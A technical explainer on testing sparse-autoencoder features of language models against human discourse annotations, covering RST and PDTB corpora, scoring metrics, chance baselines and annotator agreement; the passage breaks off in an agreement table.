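# Validating interpretability features against human-annotated discourse structure

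## What features, discourse structure and validation are

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a trained AI model. A language model turns each word or word-piece in its input (a token) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. No programmer assigned meanings to these numbers, so researchers look for patterns in them that occur with something a person can name. They call such a pattern a feature, meaning a direction or learned unit in the activations that, they propose, represents one thing.

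Each feature therefore comes with a claim about what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a writer conceding a point, and that claim can be wrong. Validating a feature means testing the claim against a standard that did not come from the method that produced the feature. Such a standard already exists for claims about discourse structure, which is how the parts of a text relate to each other. Linguists have been developing schemes for marking this structure since the 1980s, and trained annotators have applied them to more than a million words of English.

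### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, are a poor place to look for features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a combination of many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

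A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations to undo this mixing. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $z$, with $d$ numbers in it, and computes a strength for each of $m$ features:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The number of features $m$ is much larger than $d$, which gives the SAE room to pull apart what the neurons had to share. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the strengths:

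$$\hat{z} = h(z)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has its own row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the rows together form the dictionary. If only features 17 and 902 are active on some token, with strengths 2.1 and 0.4, the rebuilt activation is 2.1 times row 17, plus 0.4 times row 902, plus the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$.

The training objective, $\|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|h(z)\|_1$, keeps most strengths at zero. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths weighted by $\alpha$, so a higher $\alpha$ makes the description sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. A common alternative, the TopK design, drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

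Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for sparsity in *Position* on the grounds that a large body of text covers many concepts while any one sentence contains only a few. Sparsity often works, but the objective doesn't include meaning, so a feature can be useful for reconstruction and still match nothing that people have a word for, or match something slightly different from its obvious label. Peng and colleagues define a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a quality that a text has or lacks. They count a feature as interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

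An SAE yields too many features for people to name, so researchers usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. They often have a language model grade the resulting description too. The describing and grading models can make the same mistakes, so researchers want an outside standard, such as a linguistic corpus whose annotators labeled the texts without any feature in mind.

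Most published features represent topics. The lists that Peng and colleagues reproduce include cats, the Byzantine Empire, postal reform and symptoms of meningitis. A person can check a topic feature by reading the sentence where it fires. Discourse structure is harder to check this way because it describes a link between two stretches of text.

### Discourse structure in one short passage

Consider three sentences:

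> The trial was cancelled. Two sites had lost their data. However, the company expects approval.

Readers take the second sentence as the reason for the first, although no word in the passage marks it as one. They take the third sentence as contrary to what the cancellation would lead them to expect, which the word "however" signals. These links are discourse relations. The first is a relation of cause and the second is one of concession. A word or phrase that signals a relation is a connective. A relation is explicit if a connective signals it and implicit if the reader must infer it without one.

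A connective doesn't always show how two clauses are related. "But" can mark a contrast or a concession, and *GDTB* (Liu, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) points out that "since" can introduce a cause or a time. The order of sentences is not a reliable guide either. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) borrows a classic pair of examples from linguistics: "Max fell. John pushed him." and "John pushed Max. He fell." Readers usually take the push as the cause of the fall in both.

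Three frameworks dominate the annotation of discourse relations. The oldest is Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST). An RST annotator first cuts the text into elementary discourse units (EDUs), the smallest stretches that the scheme links to others, usually clauses. The trial passage has three, one per sentence: call them A, B and C. The annotator then joins neighbouring units, joins the results, and carries on until one tree covers the whole text. At most joins one side is the nucleus, the more prominent part, and the other is the satellite, which supports it. (Some relations, such as the items of a list, have several equal nuclei.) A plausible tree for the passage looks like this:

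```
A–C  whole passage
├── satellite (concession): A–B
│   ├── nucleus: A  The trial was cancelled.
│   └── satellite (cause): B  Two sites had lost their data.
└── nucleus: C  However, the company expects approval.
```

B explains A, so B is the satellite. The writer then accepts everything in A and B but sides with C, so A and B together are the satellite of C. Deleting the satellites leaves the nucleus, C, which serves as a rough summary.

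RST annotators choose labels by asking what effect the writer plausibly meant each part to have on the reader, rather than by starting from the words. "However" helps the annotator see the concession, but the tree would have the same shape without it, and classic RST does not record which word signaled the relation. It also allows only one relation at each join. Zeldes and colleagues show a news fragment in which a single unit contains both "but" and "then". The tree records the temporal relation that goes with "then" and cannot also include the concession that "but" suggests. Their extension, eRST, keeps the tree, adds secondary links for connectives like this "but", and ties each relation to the words or constructions that signal it.

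The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) starts from the other end. It builds no tree. Its annotators look for connectives, and for neighbouring sentences without one, and record each relation separately as two arguments, a connective and a sense. Where the text has no connective, the annotator supplies the one that would fit best. Applied to the trial passage, the scheme gives two records:

| | Implicit relation | Explicit relation |
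|---|---|---|
| Arg1 | The trial was cancelled | The trial was cancelled |
| Arg2 | Two sites had lost their data | the company expects approval |
| Connective | because (from the annotator) | however (in the text) |
| Sense | Contingency.Cause.Reason | Comparison.Concession.Arg2-as-denier |

The senses form a hierarchy with four broad classes at the top: temporal, contingency, comparison and expansion. Prasad, Webber and Lee explain in *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB* that the third level of the current version encodes only direction. For instance, the concession label "Arg2-as-denier" means that the second argument does the denying. Robaldo, Miltsakaki and Bianchini, in *Corpus-based Semantics of Concession*, define concession as a relation in which one argument raises an expectation and the other denies it. For example, a cancelled trial suggests that there will be no approval, but the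 company expects approval anyway.

The arguments are as short as the relation allows, so the explicit record pairs C with A alone, while RST pairs C with A and B together. This difference determines which tokens count as inside the relation when someone compares a feature with the annotation.

PDTB also covers relations signalled by expressions that are not on its list of connectives. For example, "this causes" can signal the same relation as "because", and "had I gone" expresses a condition without using "if". Annotators label these AltLex and AltLexC, for alternative lexicalization. Separate labels cover a question with its answer, and neighbouring sentences that share only an entity they both talk about.

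Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), like RST, links units across a whole document, but it produces a graph in which one unit can have several relations. An SDRT analysis of "John bought an apartment. But he rented it." records both a narration and a contrast between the two sentences.

### The annotated corpora

How useful these schemes are for testing features depends on how much text, and what kind, people have annotated with them.

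| Corpus | Framework | Text | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | RST | Wall Street Journal articles | 385 documents, about 209,000 tokens, 21,789 EDUs |
| PDTB 3 | PDTB | Wall Street Journal articles | about 2,160 documents, 1.16 million tokens, 53,628 relations |
| GUM, version 11 | RST and eRST | many genres, spoken and written | 255 documents, about 255,000 tokens, 32,428 EDUs |
| GDTB | PDTB | 16 genres, from GUM version 10 | 235 documents, about 228,000 tokens, 13,622 relations |
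| STAC | SDRT | chat from an online game | 1,101 documents, about 52,000 tokens, 12,271 relations |
| Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus | SDRT | dialogue from the game Minecraft | 440 documents, about 231,000 tokens, 27,848 relations |

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *RST Discourse Treebank* (2002), or RST-DT, was the first large RST corpus. It has 78 relation labels, one of the largest sets anyone has used, and automatic systems often collapse them into 16 classes. All but four of its articles also appear in the third version of the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB 3), so a researcher can check one feature against two independent analyses of the same text. According to *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019), this version added about 13,000 relations to the 40,600 in the second. Most of the new relations hold within a single sentence, for instance between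 a main clause and a purpose clause, or between two verb phrases joined by "and".

Both corpora consist of newspaper prose, and PDTB's articles date from 1989. GUM, the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus, was created partly to provide newer and more varied text. It is freely available and includes conversations, courtroom transcripts, vlogs, fiction, academic articles and how-to guides. GDTB is a version of GUM with PDTB-style annotations.

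A relation classifier can be much less accurate on genres it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained one on PDTB 3 and tested it on both PDTB and GDTB. Its accuracy on explicit relations was 88% on PDTB and 68% on GDTB. On implicit relations, it was 60% on PDTB and 40% on GDTB, falling to 11% on GDTB's conversations. Connectives mean roughly the same thing across genres, but the cues for relations without a connective vary. A feature checked only on the Wall Street Journal could likewise fail on other genres.

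Liu and colleagues built GDTB from GUM's existing eRST trees. They converted the trees with rules, had a fine-tuned language model propose the missing connectives, and used a trained classifier to settle many of the ambiguous senses. People then corrected all 1,531 relations in the test set, but only the most error-prone categories in the rest. The test set therefore has gold labels, meaning human judgements that a test can treat as correct, while the remainder mixes human judgements with model output. That mixture is a problem for a validation that is supposed to be independent of language models, so the safest course is to use only the test set, even though it is small.

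The DISRPT collection (Discourse Relation Parsing and Treebanking) gathers corpora like these into one format for a recurring competition between automatic systems. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 datasets, 16 languages and six frameworks. Five experts mapped 306 original relation labels from the 2023 data to 17 shared ones, such as cause, concession, elaboration and purpose. Researchers can therefore test whether a feature for concession behaves similarly in English news and Turkish talks. The mapping loses some detail. For example, the shared "temporal" label does not distinguish overlapping events from sequential ones. Counts can also differ from those in the original releases. DISRPT lists 47,792 relations for PDTB 3, compared with the 53,628 given above, mostly because it leaves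 out links based on a shared entity.

The competition's results also suggest why human labels are still worth having. The 2025 rules capped each system at four billion parameters. The best system for finding EDU boundaries reached a mean F1 (a score that penalizes both missed and false boundaries) of 91.6 out of 100 when given sentence boundaries. Another team's system did best at labelling relations, choosing the right label 71% of the time on average. Human annotators also disagree about relations, often enough to limit what we can conclude from any score against their labels.

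### Three claims a validation might support

Suppose an SAE feature is described as "concession" and fires on the third sentence of the trial passage. Someone who reports that the annotations confirm this description could mean that the feature fires where annotators marked concession, that it represents concession, or that the model uses it to process concession. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

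Feature-matching studies test whether a feature fires where a discourse category occurs. They run a model over an annotated corpus and count how often the feature's activity coincides with the annotators' marks, and how often either occurs without the other. But a detector for the word "however" would also overlap with concession. More than half of GDTB's relations (7,202 of 13,622) are explicit, meaning that a connective marks them, so a feature that responds only to connectives could overlap with many of them and be mistaken for a discourse feature.

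The claim that a feature represents concession means that its activity follows the relation even when the surface cues change. The corpora supply cases that separate the relation from its cues. If "However" is deleted from the trial passage, many readers will still read the third sentence as a concession, so a feature that stops activating was probably tracking the word. Ambiguous connectives keep the word the same while the relation changes. A feature for cause should activate on the causal "since" but not on the temporal one. AltLex cases signal a relation in words that a simple connective detector would miss. Feature-matching studies are relevant to this claim when they include such controls, and an unfamiliar genre provides a further test.

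Probing studies give less direct evidence about individual features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover implicit concession from the activations, they contain that information, though it may be spread over thousands of features with no single feature representing it. A match can also fail because the SAE's reconstruction loses part of what the activations contain. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison over 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers using SAE features never beat classifiers using the raw activations. They conclude that SAEs are better for discovering unspecified concepts than for detecting concepts specified in advance. Discourse relations are specified in advance, so a researcher who finds no SAE feature for concession should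 run a probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

Overlap with human annotations cannot show whether the model uses the feature, because that is a causal question. Intervention studies test it by changing the model's activity and observing the output. A model given the first two sentences of the trial passage followed by "However," should continue with something that goes against the bad news. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the activity on this input with activity from another input, such as the same text ending in "Therefore,". If swapping only the supposed concession feature changes the continuation to "the company has withdrawn its application", the feature affected how the model handled the connective.

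Results on steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's value to change what a model writes, are a reason to treat this question separately from the other two. In an experiment that Peng and colleagues summarize, researchers took the SAE feature that best predicted a concept's presence, raised its value, and had a language model judge whether the output was fluent, relevant and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning both worked better, so the feature that best detected a concept was not the best way to produce it. The model may still use such features, since a prompt can act through many of them at once. Successful steering does not prove that the model relies on a feature, because forcing the feature far above its normal range can change the output even if the model hardly uses it in ordinary reading.

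Matching and probing studies treat the annotations as the correct answers and score their results against them. Intervention studies use the annotations to choose which passages to test and to predict what should change, but their evidence comes from the model's output.

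## How a feature is scored against annotated text

To score a feature against an annotated corpus, the researcher records where the feature fires and where the annotators put the label, then measures the overlap. The score depends on several choices, and careless ones can make a useless feature look good.

### From activations to a score

The first step is to run the corpus through the language model and record the feature's strength on every token. Each document should go in whole, or in the longest passages the model can process, because the relation between two sentences may depend on what came before them.

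Annotators label units rather than tokens, so the researcher next pools the token values over each EDU, or over each pair of arguments in a PDTB corpus, to get one number per unit. The usual options are the highest value in the unit, the mean, and the value on the last token. Taking the highest value favours long units. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire somewhere in about 10% of ten-token units and 26% of thirty-token units, so it will seem to detect any relation that tends to occur in long ones. The mean removes this bias but can give a low score to a feature that fires strongly on a single word.

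A threshold then determines whether each activation value counts as the feature firing. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features from image models to attributes that people labelled, and count any value above zero as firing. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

Finally, the researcher compares the yeses and noes with the gold labels. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that land on labelled units. Recall is the share of labelled units on which the feature fires. F1 combines them:

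$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{firings} + \text{labelled units}}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a feature can't score well by firing everywhere, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by firing only once and being right.

These numbers mean little without the base rate, the share of all units that carry the label. If 3% of units are concessions, a feature that fires at random will have a precision of about 3%, so a precision of 30% would be ten times better than chance. Accuracy is not useful for rare labels, since a feature that never fires would be correct on 97% of the units in this example.

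Another common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled unit has a higher feature value than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect feature scores 1. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing common and rare relations. But it can be high even for a feature that is usually wrong when it fires. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of concessions and 15% of everything else. Its AUROC is about 0.83 whatever the mix of units. Its precision is 84% on a test set where half the units are concessions, but only 14% in ordinary text where 3% are. A researcher who reports results on a balanced test set should therefore also report precision at the natural base rate.

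### Where to read the feature

A discourse relation holds between two spans, so it's not obvious which tokens a feature for it should activate on. Take the trial passage again: "The trial was cancelled. Two sites had lost their data. However, the company expects approval." Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations on a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Activations on the first sentence can reflect at most a guess that a concession will follow. Activations on "However" can reflect the connective and the bad news, but not what the company expects. The model hasn't processed both sides of the relation until the end of the third sentence.

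The annotations don't always put the label on the later unit. *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?* (Liu, Aoyama and Zeldes, 2023) converts RST trees into a simpler form in which each EDU has a single link to a parent unit. This makes scoring easier because every EDU gets one label. In the trial passage, however, the first sentence, "The trial was cancelled", heads the satellite of the concession, so the conversion puts the concession label on it. A researcher who read the feature on that sentence would record a miss however good the feature was. The solution is to find both units that the relation links and read the feature in the later one.

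The last token of the later unit is a natural place to measure a feature's activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured activations at the period in three language models, because earlier work had found that the activation there captures the content of the preceding sentence. Their sentences all had the same form, such as "the actor will see the chef", and they tested how well SAE features picked out each combination of a word and its role, such as "actor" as the subject. The average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. So the activation at a period can contain specific information about who did what, and an SAE can separate that information into features. But these were very simple sentences with no relations between them, and a concession may be encoded less clearly.

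Measuring activation only at the last token would miss a feature that fires on the connective. The connective can also come before both clauses. In "Although the trial was cancelled, the company expects approval", the first word signals the concession before either clause appears. A sensible study would test more than one token position and report the results for each, though each added position increases the likelihood of a match by chance.

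### A worked example

In this invented example, annotators have divided a corpus into 10,000 units and marked 300 as concessions. An SAE feature with the description "concession" fires on 400 units, 180 of which are concessions. For comparison, a researcher lists connectives that often signal concession, such as "but", "however" and "although", and flags every unit that contains one. This method flags 500 units, 210 of which are concessions.

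| | Units | Base rate | Flagged | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective list, whole corpus | 10,000 | 3% | 500 | 210 | 42% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Feature, whole corpus | 10,000 | 3% | 400 | 180 | 45% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Feature, units with a listed connective | 500 | 42% | 340 | 171 | 50% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Feature, all other units | 9,500 | 0.9% | 60 | 9 | 15% | 10% | 0.12 |

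Compared with chance, the feature does very well. A feature that fired on 400 units at random would hit about 12 concessions and have an F1 of 0.03. So the feature's activity is clearly related to concession. (Accuracy would hide this. The feature makes 340 errors, counting false alarms and misses, while a feature that never fired would make only 300.)

A list of words like "but" and "however", which anyone could write in a minute, gets a slightly higher F1 than the feature. The overall score therefore gives no reason to describe the feature as "concession" rather than "words like 'but' and 'however'".

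The units without a listed connective are more informative, because the list cannot identify any concessions there. The feature fires on 60 of these units and hits 9 of the 90 remaining concessions, which is a precision of 15% against a base rate of just under 1%. Chance would give fewer than one hit, so the feature must be responding to something beyond the listed words. But it misses the other 81 concessions, and the nine hits are few enough to read one by one. They might contain a phrase that the researcher left off the list, such as "in spite of this", in which case the feature would still be tracking wording. Even if the units were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from about 8% to 26%, and units from the same document are not independent.

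Among units that do contain a listed connective, the feature fires on 81% of concessions and 58% of the other units, so it separates the two a little. It could be distinguishing the "but" of concession from the "but" of contrast. Or it could just fire more on "although", which nearly always signals concession, than on "but", which often doesn't. To find out which, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison for each connective separately.

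This feature can fairly be described as responding mostly to connectives, with some sensitivity to concessions that lack one. Its F1 of 0.51 alone would have supported a much stronger claim.

### How much connectives explain

Liu and colleagues annotated connectives by hand in the test set of RST-DT and in the development and test sets of GUM version 9. Connectives marked only 17.0% of the relations in RST-DT and 21.7% in GUM. These shares are far below GDTB's, which is more than half, partly because an RST tree also labels relations between whole sections of a document, and those are less likely to have a connective.

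A connective baseline is worth running despite the low averages, because the share of relations marked by a connective varies widely by type. In GUM, connectives mark 91.7% of contingency relations (mostly with "if"), 55.5% of adversative relations (the class that includes concession) and 53.5% of causal relations, but only 5.8% of elaborations and 1.7% of evaluations. A feature for condition will therefore have great trouble beating a word list, while a high score on elaboration would need an explanation other than connectives.

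Implicit relations are also harder for systems built to find relations. Liu and colleagues cite a PDTB parser with an F1 of 62.75 out of 100 on explicit relations and 40.71 on implicit ones. They also studied distractors, their term for connectives that do not signal the relation in the gold tree. For example, a unit labelled as an elaboration might contain "but". The two RST parsers they tested got more than 60% of the GUM units with distractors wrong. In about two thirds of those errors, the parser's label fitted the distractor. If systems trained on relation labels follow the connective this often, an SAE feature could easily do the same.

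This makes distractors good test cases. A concession feature that fires on every "but", including the distractors, probably detects the word rather than concession. However, some apparent false alarms may be relations that the first tree could not include. In the few test documents that a second person had annotated, 9 of 12 distractors corresponded to a relation that the second annotator had chosen.

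A feature might follow shortcuts other than connectives, such as clause type, length or position in the sentence, which are all easy to detect. In a regression predicting where parsers would make errors in GUM, the presence of a connective was a significant predictor until the researchers added whether the unit was a subordinate clause, though it regained some significance in a fuller regression. A small classifier given all these cues but none of the model's activations would be a stronger baseline than a word list.

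### The best of many features

So far we have assumed that the feature already has a description. Researchers often start with the labels instead, scoring every feature in the SAE against the concession labels and reporting the best one. With enough features, the best one will score well by chance, even if none has anything to do with concession.

Suppose the corpus has 20 concessions and 2,000 other units, and the SAE has 16,000 features whose values are continuous, independent and unrelated to the labels. With $P$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled units, the AUROC of a single such feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

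$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{P + N + 1}{12PN}} = \sqrt{\frac{2021}{480{,}000}} \approx 0.065$$

A single feature will therefore usually score between 0.37 and 0.63. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score among 16,000 features will typically be about four standard deviations above the mean, at roughly $0.5 + 4 \times 0.065 = 0.76$. A reader who didn't know about the other 15,999 features might well take 0.76 as evidence of a concession feature.

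The number of labelled examples affects the best score expected by chance much more than the number of features does. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,072 features raises that score only to about 0.79, while increasing the number of labelled concessions from 20 to 200 lowers it to about 0.59. This is a problem for discourse work because the most trustworthy annotated datasets tend to be small. GDTB's fully corrected test set has 1,531 relations, which may include only a few dozen examples of a rarer sense. The formula behind these figures is only a rough guide, because real SAE features are correlated with each other and zero on most units.

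Choosing the threshold that gives a feature its best score is also a form of selection. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from models, reports each SAE feature's best score over nine thresholds. A researcher who tried nine thresholds, three pooling methods and ten layers would have 270 chances to find a good score for every feature position in the dictionary.

**Held-out documents.** The simplest remedy is to choose the feature, threshold, layer and pooling method on one part of the corpus and report the score on another. If a feature was chosen because it scored well by chance, its score will fall back towards 0.5. The corpus should be split by document, since units from one text share an author, a topic and a vocabulary. If units from the same text were in both parts, a feature for the topic could score well on both. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features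 that belong to a visual concept, likewise holds out 20% of images whole, so that patches of one image never appear in both sets.

To estimate how high the best score tends to go by chance, the researcher can shuffle the concession labels among the units, repeat the entire search, and record the best score. This is repeated a few hundred times. Shuffling the labels leaves the feature activations unchanged, so the estimate accounts for their correlations and zeros. It's best to shuffle within documents so that each document keeps its number of concessions.

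Shuffling the labels can rule out chance as the explanation for a feature's score, but not confounds. It breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including the connectives, so a feature that only detects "however" will easily score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) has a similar limit. It matches features between separately trained SAEs for image models, and 640 of 1,536 real matches passed its test, compared with none of 4,608 shuffled pairs. Because the shuffling changed only which features were paired, the paper draws no conclusion from it about what the SAEs had learned.

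To test whether a match depends on what the language model learned, a researcher can train an SAE on the activations of a model with the same architecture but random weights, then repeat the search. Any score this SAE reaches comes from the text and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, language models could describe the features of the random models about as accurately as those of the trained ones.

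However, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This makes a random model a useful baseline for discourse. Even with random weights, the word "but" gets the same starting vector each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and that feature will overlap with concession. If the trained model's best feature scores no higher, its score is not evidence that the model has learned anything about concession.

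Heap and colleagues randomized the models in several ways. They used Pythia's weights from before training, resampled all the weights at the scale of the trained ones, and resampled everything except the vectors that represent individual words. The last version is probably the hardest baseline for a discourse feature to beat, because trained word vectors may already group "but", "however" and "yet" together.

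A different control keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only slightly from where they started. They then selected the feature that best separated texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trained a classifier on that feature. The randomized SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The researchers conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate this kind of score, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The language model's activations may well contain the concept, but a good match doesn't show that the SAE has found the direction the model uses.

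Klotz and colleagues include a control of this type in their metric by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matched features changed in the right direction. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the changes. A study that reported only overlap with the annotations could therefore favor the worse SAE. For discourse, the nearest equivalent to the image pairs would be pairs of passages that differ only in the discourse relation.

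The score of the best single feature can also understate what an SAE contains, because a concept sometimes splits across several features. One might fire on concessions with "but" and another on concessions with "although", and neither would have high recall. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a group, starting with the feature that best matches the labels. They remove the examples it covers, add the feature that best matches the rest, and repeat until the group's F1 stops improving. Groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. ESSI instead takes the smallest group that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using every feature. Both methods make chance matches more likely, so testing on held-out documents matters even more.

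A feature that passes these checks may still have little to do with how the model handles the concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to interpret their features and 20% to test the interpretations. A feature passed the first test if it fired more than four times as often as expected before a particular next token. All 16 dummy features failed this test. The researchers then removed strongly matched features from Pythia models, one at a time. This harmed predictions of the associated token more than other predictions for 45% of the matched features, compared with 0.5% of equally active control features. A good match was therefore a useful sign, but most matched features failed the second test.

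### Precedents in images, proteins and templated sentences

Researchers have used versions of this procedure where the labels are clearer than discourse relations, and their choices of control are worth copying.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested individual neurons in image-recognition networks against Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. They treated the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations as firing and compared the resulting regions with the labels for 1,197 concepts. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both the neuron's region and the labelled region divided by the area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.08, since F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.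 *Network Dissection* reports that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

With so many concepts and such a low threshold, some matches must be luck, and the most valuable part of the study is a control for this. The researchers rotated a layer of 256 neurons, replacing each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contained the same information and went through the same search, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So most of the matches depended on the particular neurons the network had learned. Someone testing discourse features could likewise compare an SAE's directions with random ones.

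Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each neuron most. For the last layer they examined, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few words for the simple patterns that neurons in that layer detect. Annotated discourse has the same limitation, because a feature would score badly if it tracked a real distinction that no annotation scheme makes.

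Proteins offer a closer parallel to text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model whose tokens are amino acids, and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have labelled functional regions of proteins. They tested 433 concepts at five thresholds, picking the best feature and threshold on one half of a set of 50,000 proteins and reporting scores on the other half. Up to 2,548 features per layer had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept in both halves, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons.

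Simon and Zou also found that labels can cover much longer stretches than features do. One feature fired on two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside those regions, but its recall was 0.011 because it missed the other positions. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per region, which raised this feature's recall to 1.0. Discourse researchers face the same mismatch when a feature fires on one word of a long argument. The adjustment is reasonable but generous, since a longer region gives a feature more chances to score a hit. Any baseline should therefore get the same adjustment.

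When Simon and Zou repeated their analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, they found no features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts but hundreds that matched individual amino acids. A discourse study should hope for a similar pattern, in which the random model yields features for single words and only the trained model yields features for relations. Some of their apparent false alarms turned out to be gaps in the database. For example, one feature fired strongly on a protein where Swiss-Prot had no label for a certain motif, but another database listed the motif there. Researchers should therefore read a feature's false alarms before counting them all against it.

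In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) wrote sentences whose properties they already knew, so they needed no annotators. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, should complete with "Mary". Three variables describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Earlier research had shown that the model uses these variables to find the answer. They scored each SAE feature against the variables and their combinations, and many features had an F1 above 0.8 for at least one of these interpretations. They describe this part of the work as exploratory, and each feature's score is again the best of many, because they kept only its best interpretation.

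Their more original idea was to measure what a good set of features could achieve. For each value of a variable, they averaged the activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a dictionary of supervised features that match the labels by construction. They used these features and the SAE features to edit the model's activations, for instance by replacing "John" with "Mary", and checked whether the model produced the same next word as it would have if the sentence itself had changed. Two newer SAE designs came close to the supervised features, an older one did markedly worse, and an SAE with randomly frozen directions did worse still. The best results came from SAEs trained on the task's own sentences rather than on general web text. They also tested whether the SAE's reconstructions were sufficient and necessary for the task.

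The same approach would work for discourse, using templates to generate sentences that express concession or cause. It would remove most of the doubt about the labels, but the sentences would be artificial, and a feature that worked on them might fail on a news article or a conversation. Makelov and colleagues also began with variables that the model was known to use, whereas concession and cause are categories that linguists devised to describe texts. A model might handle the same texts well using different categories.

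## How far annotators agree, and what that does to a score

Two trained annotators will label some relations in the same text differently. So some of the mismatches between a feature and the gold labels come from the labels, and a researcher should estimate how many before attributing the mismatches to the feature.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way, is misleadingly high when a label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 100 of 1,000 relations as concessions, and 60 of those relations are the same. They agree on those 60 and on the 860 that neither marked, or 92% of the total. If each had picked 100 relations at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because neither would have marked most of the relations.

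Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label equally often as before. In the example, $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.10 / 0.18 \approx 0.56$, which means that 92% agreement is a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

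### What annotators agree about

*How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?* (Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman, 2017) gives agreement figures for RST-DT and version 2 of PDTB. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on GDTB and cite figures for several other corpora that use PDTB-style labels. One of these is DiscoGeM (Scholman, Dong and colleagues, 2022), in which ten crowd workers labeled each of 6,505 implicit relations from political speeches, literature and encyclopedia articles.

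| Corpus | What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | which stretches of text form a part of the tree | 86.8% |
| RST-DT | which part is the nucleus | 80.7% |
| RST-DT | relation label | 72% |
| PDTB 2 | exact extent of the arguments | 90.2% (explicit), 85.1% (implicit) |
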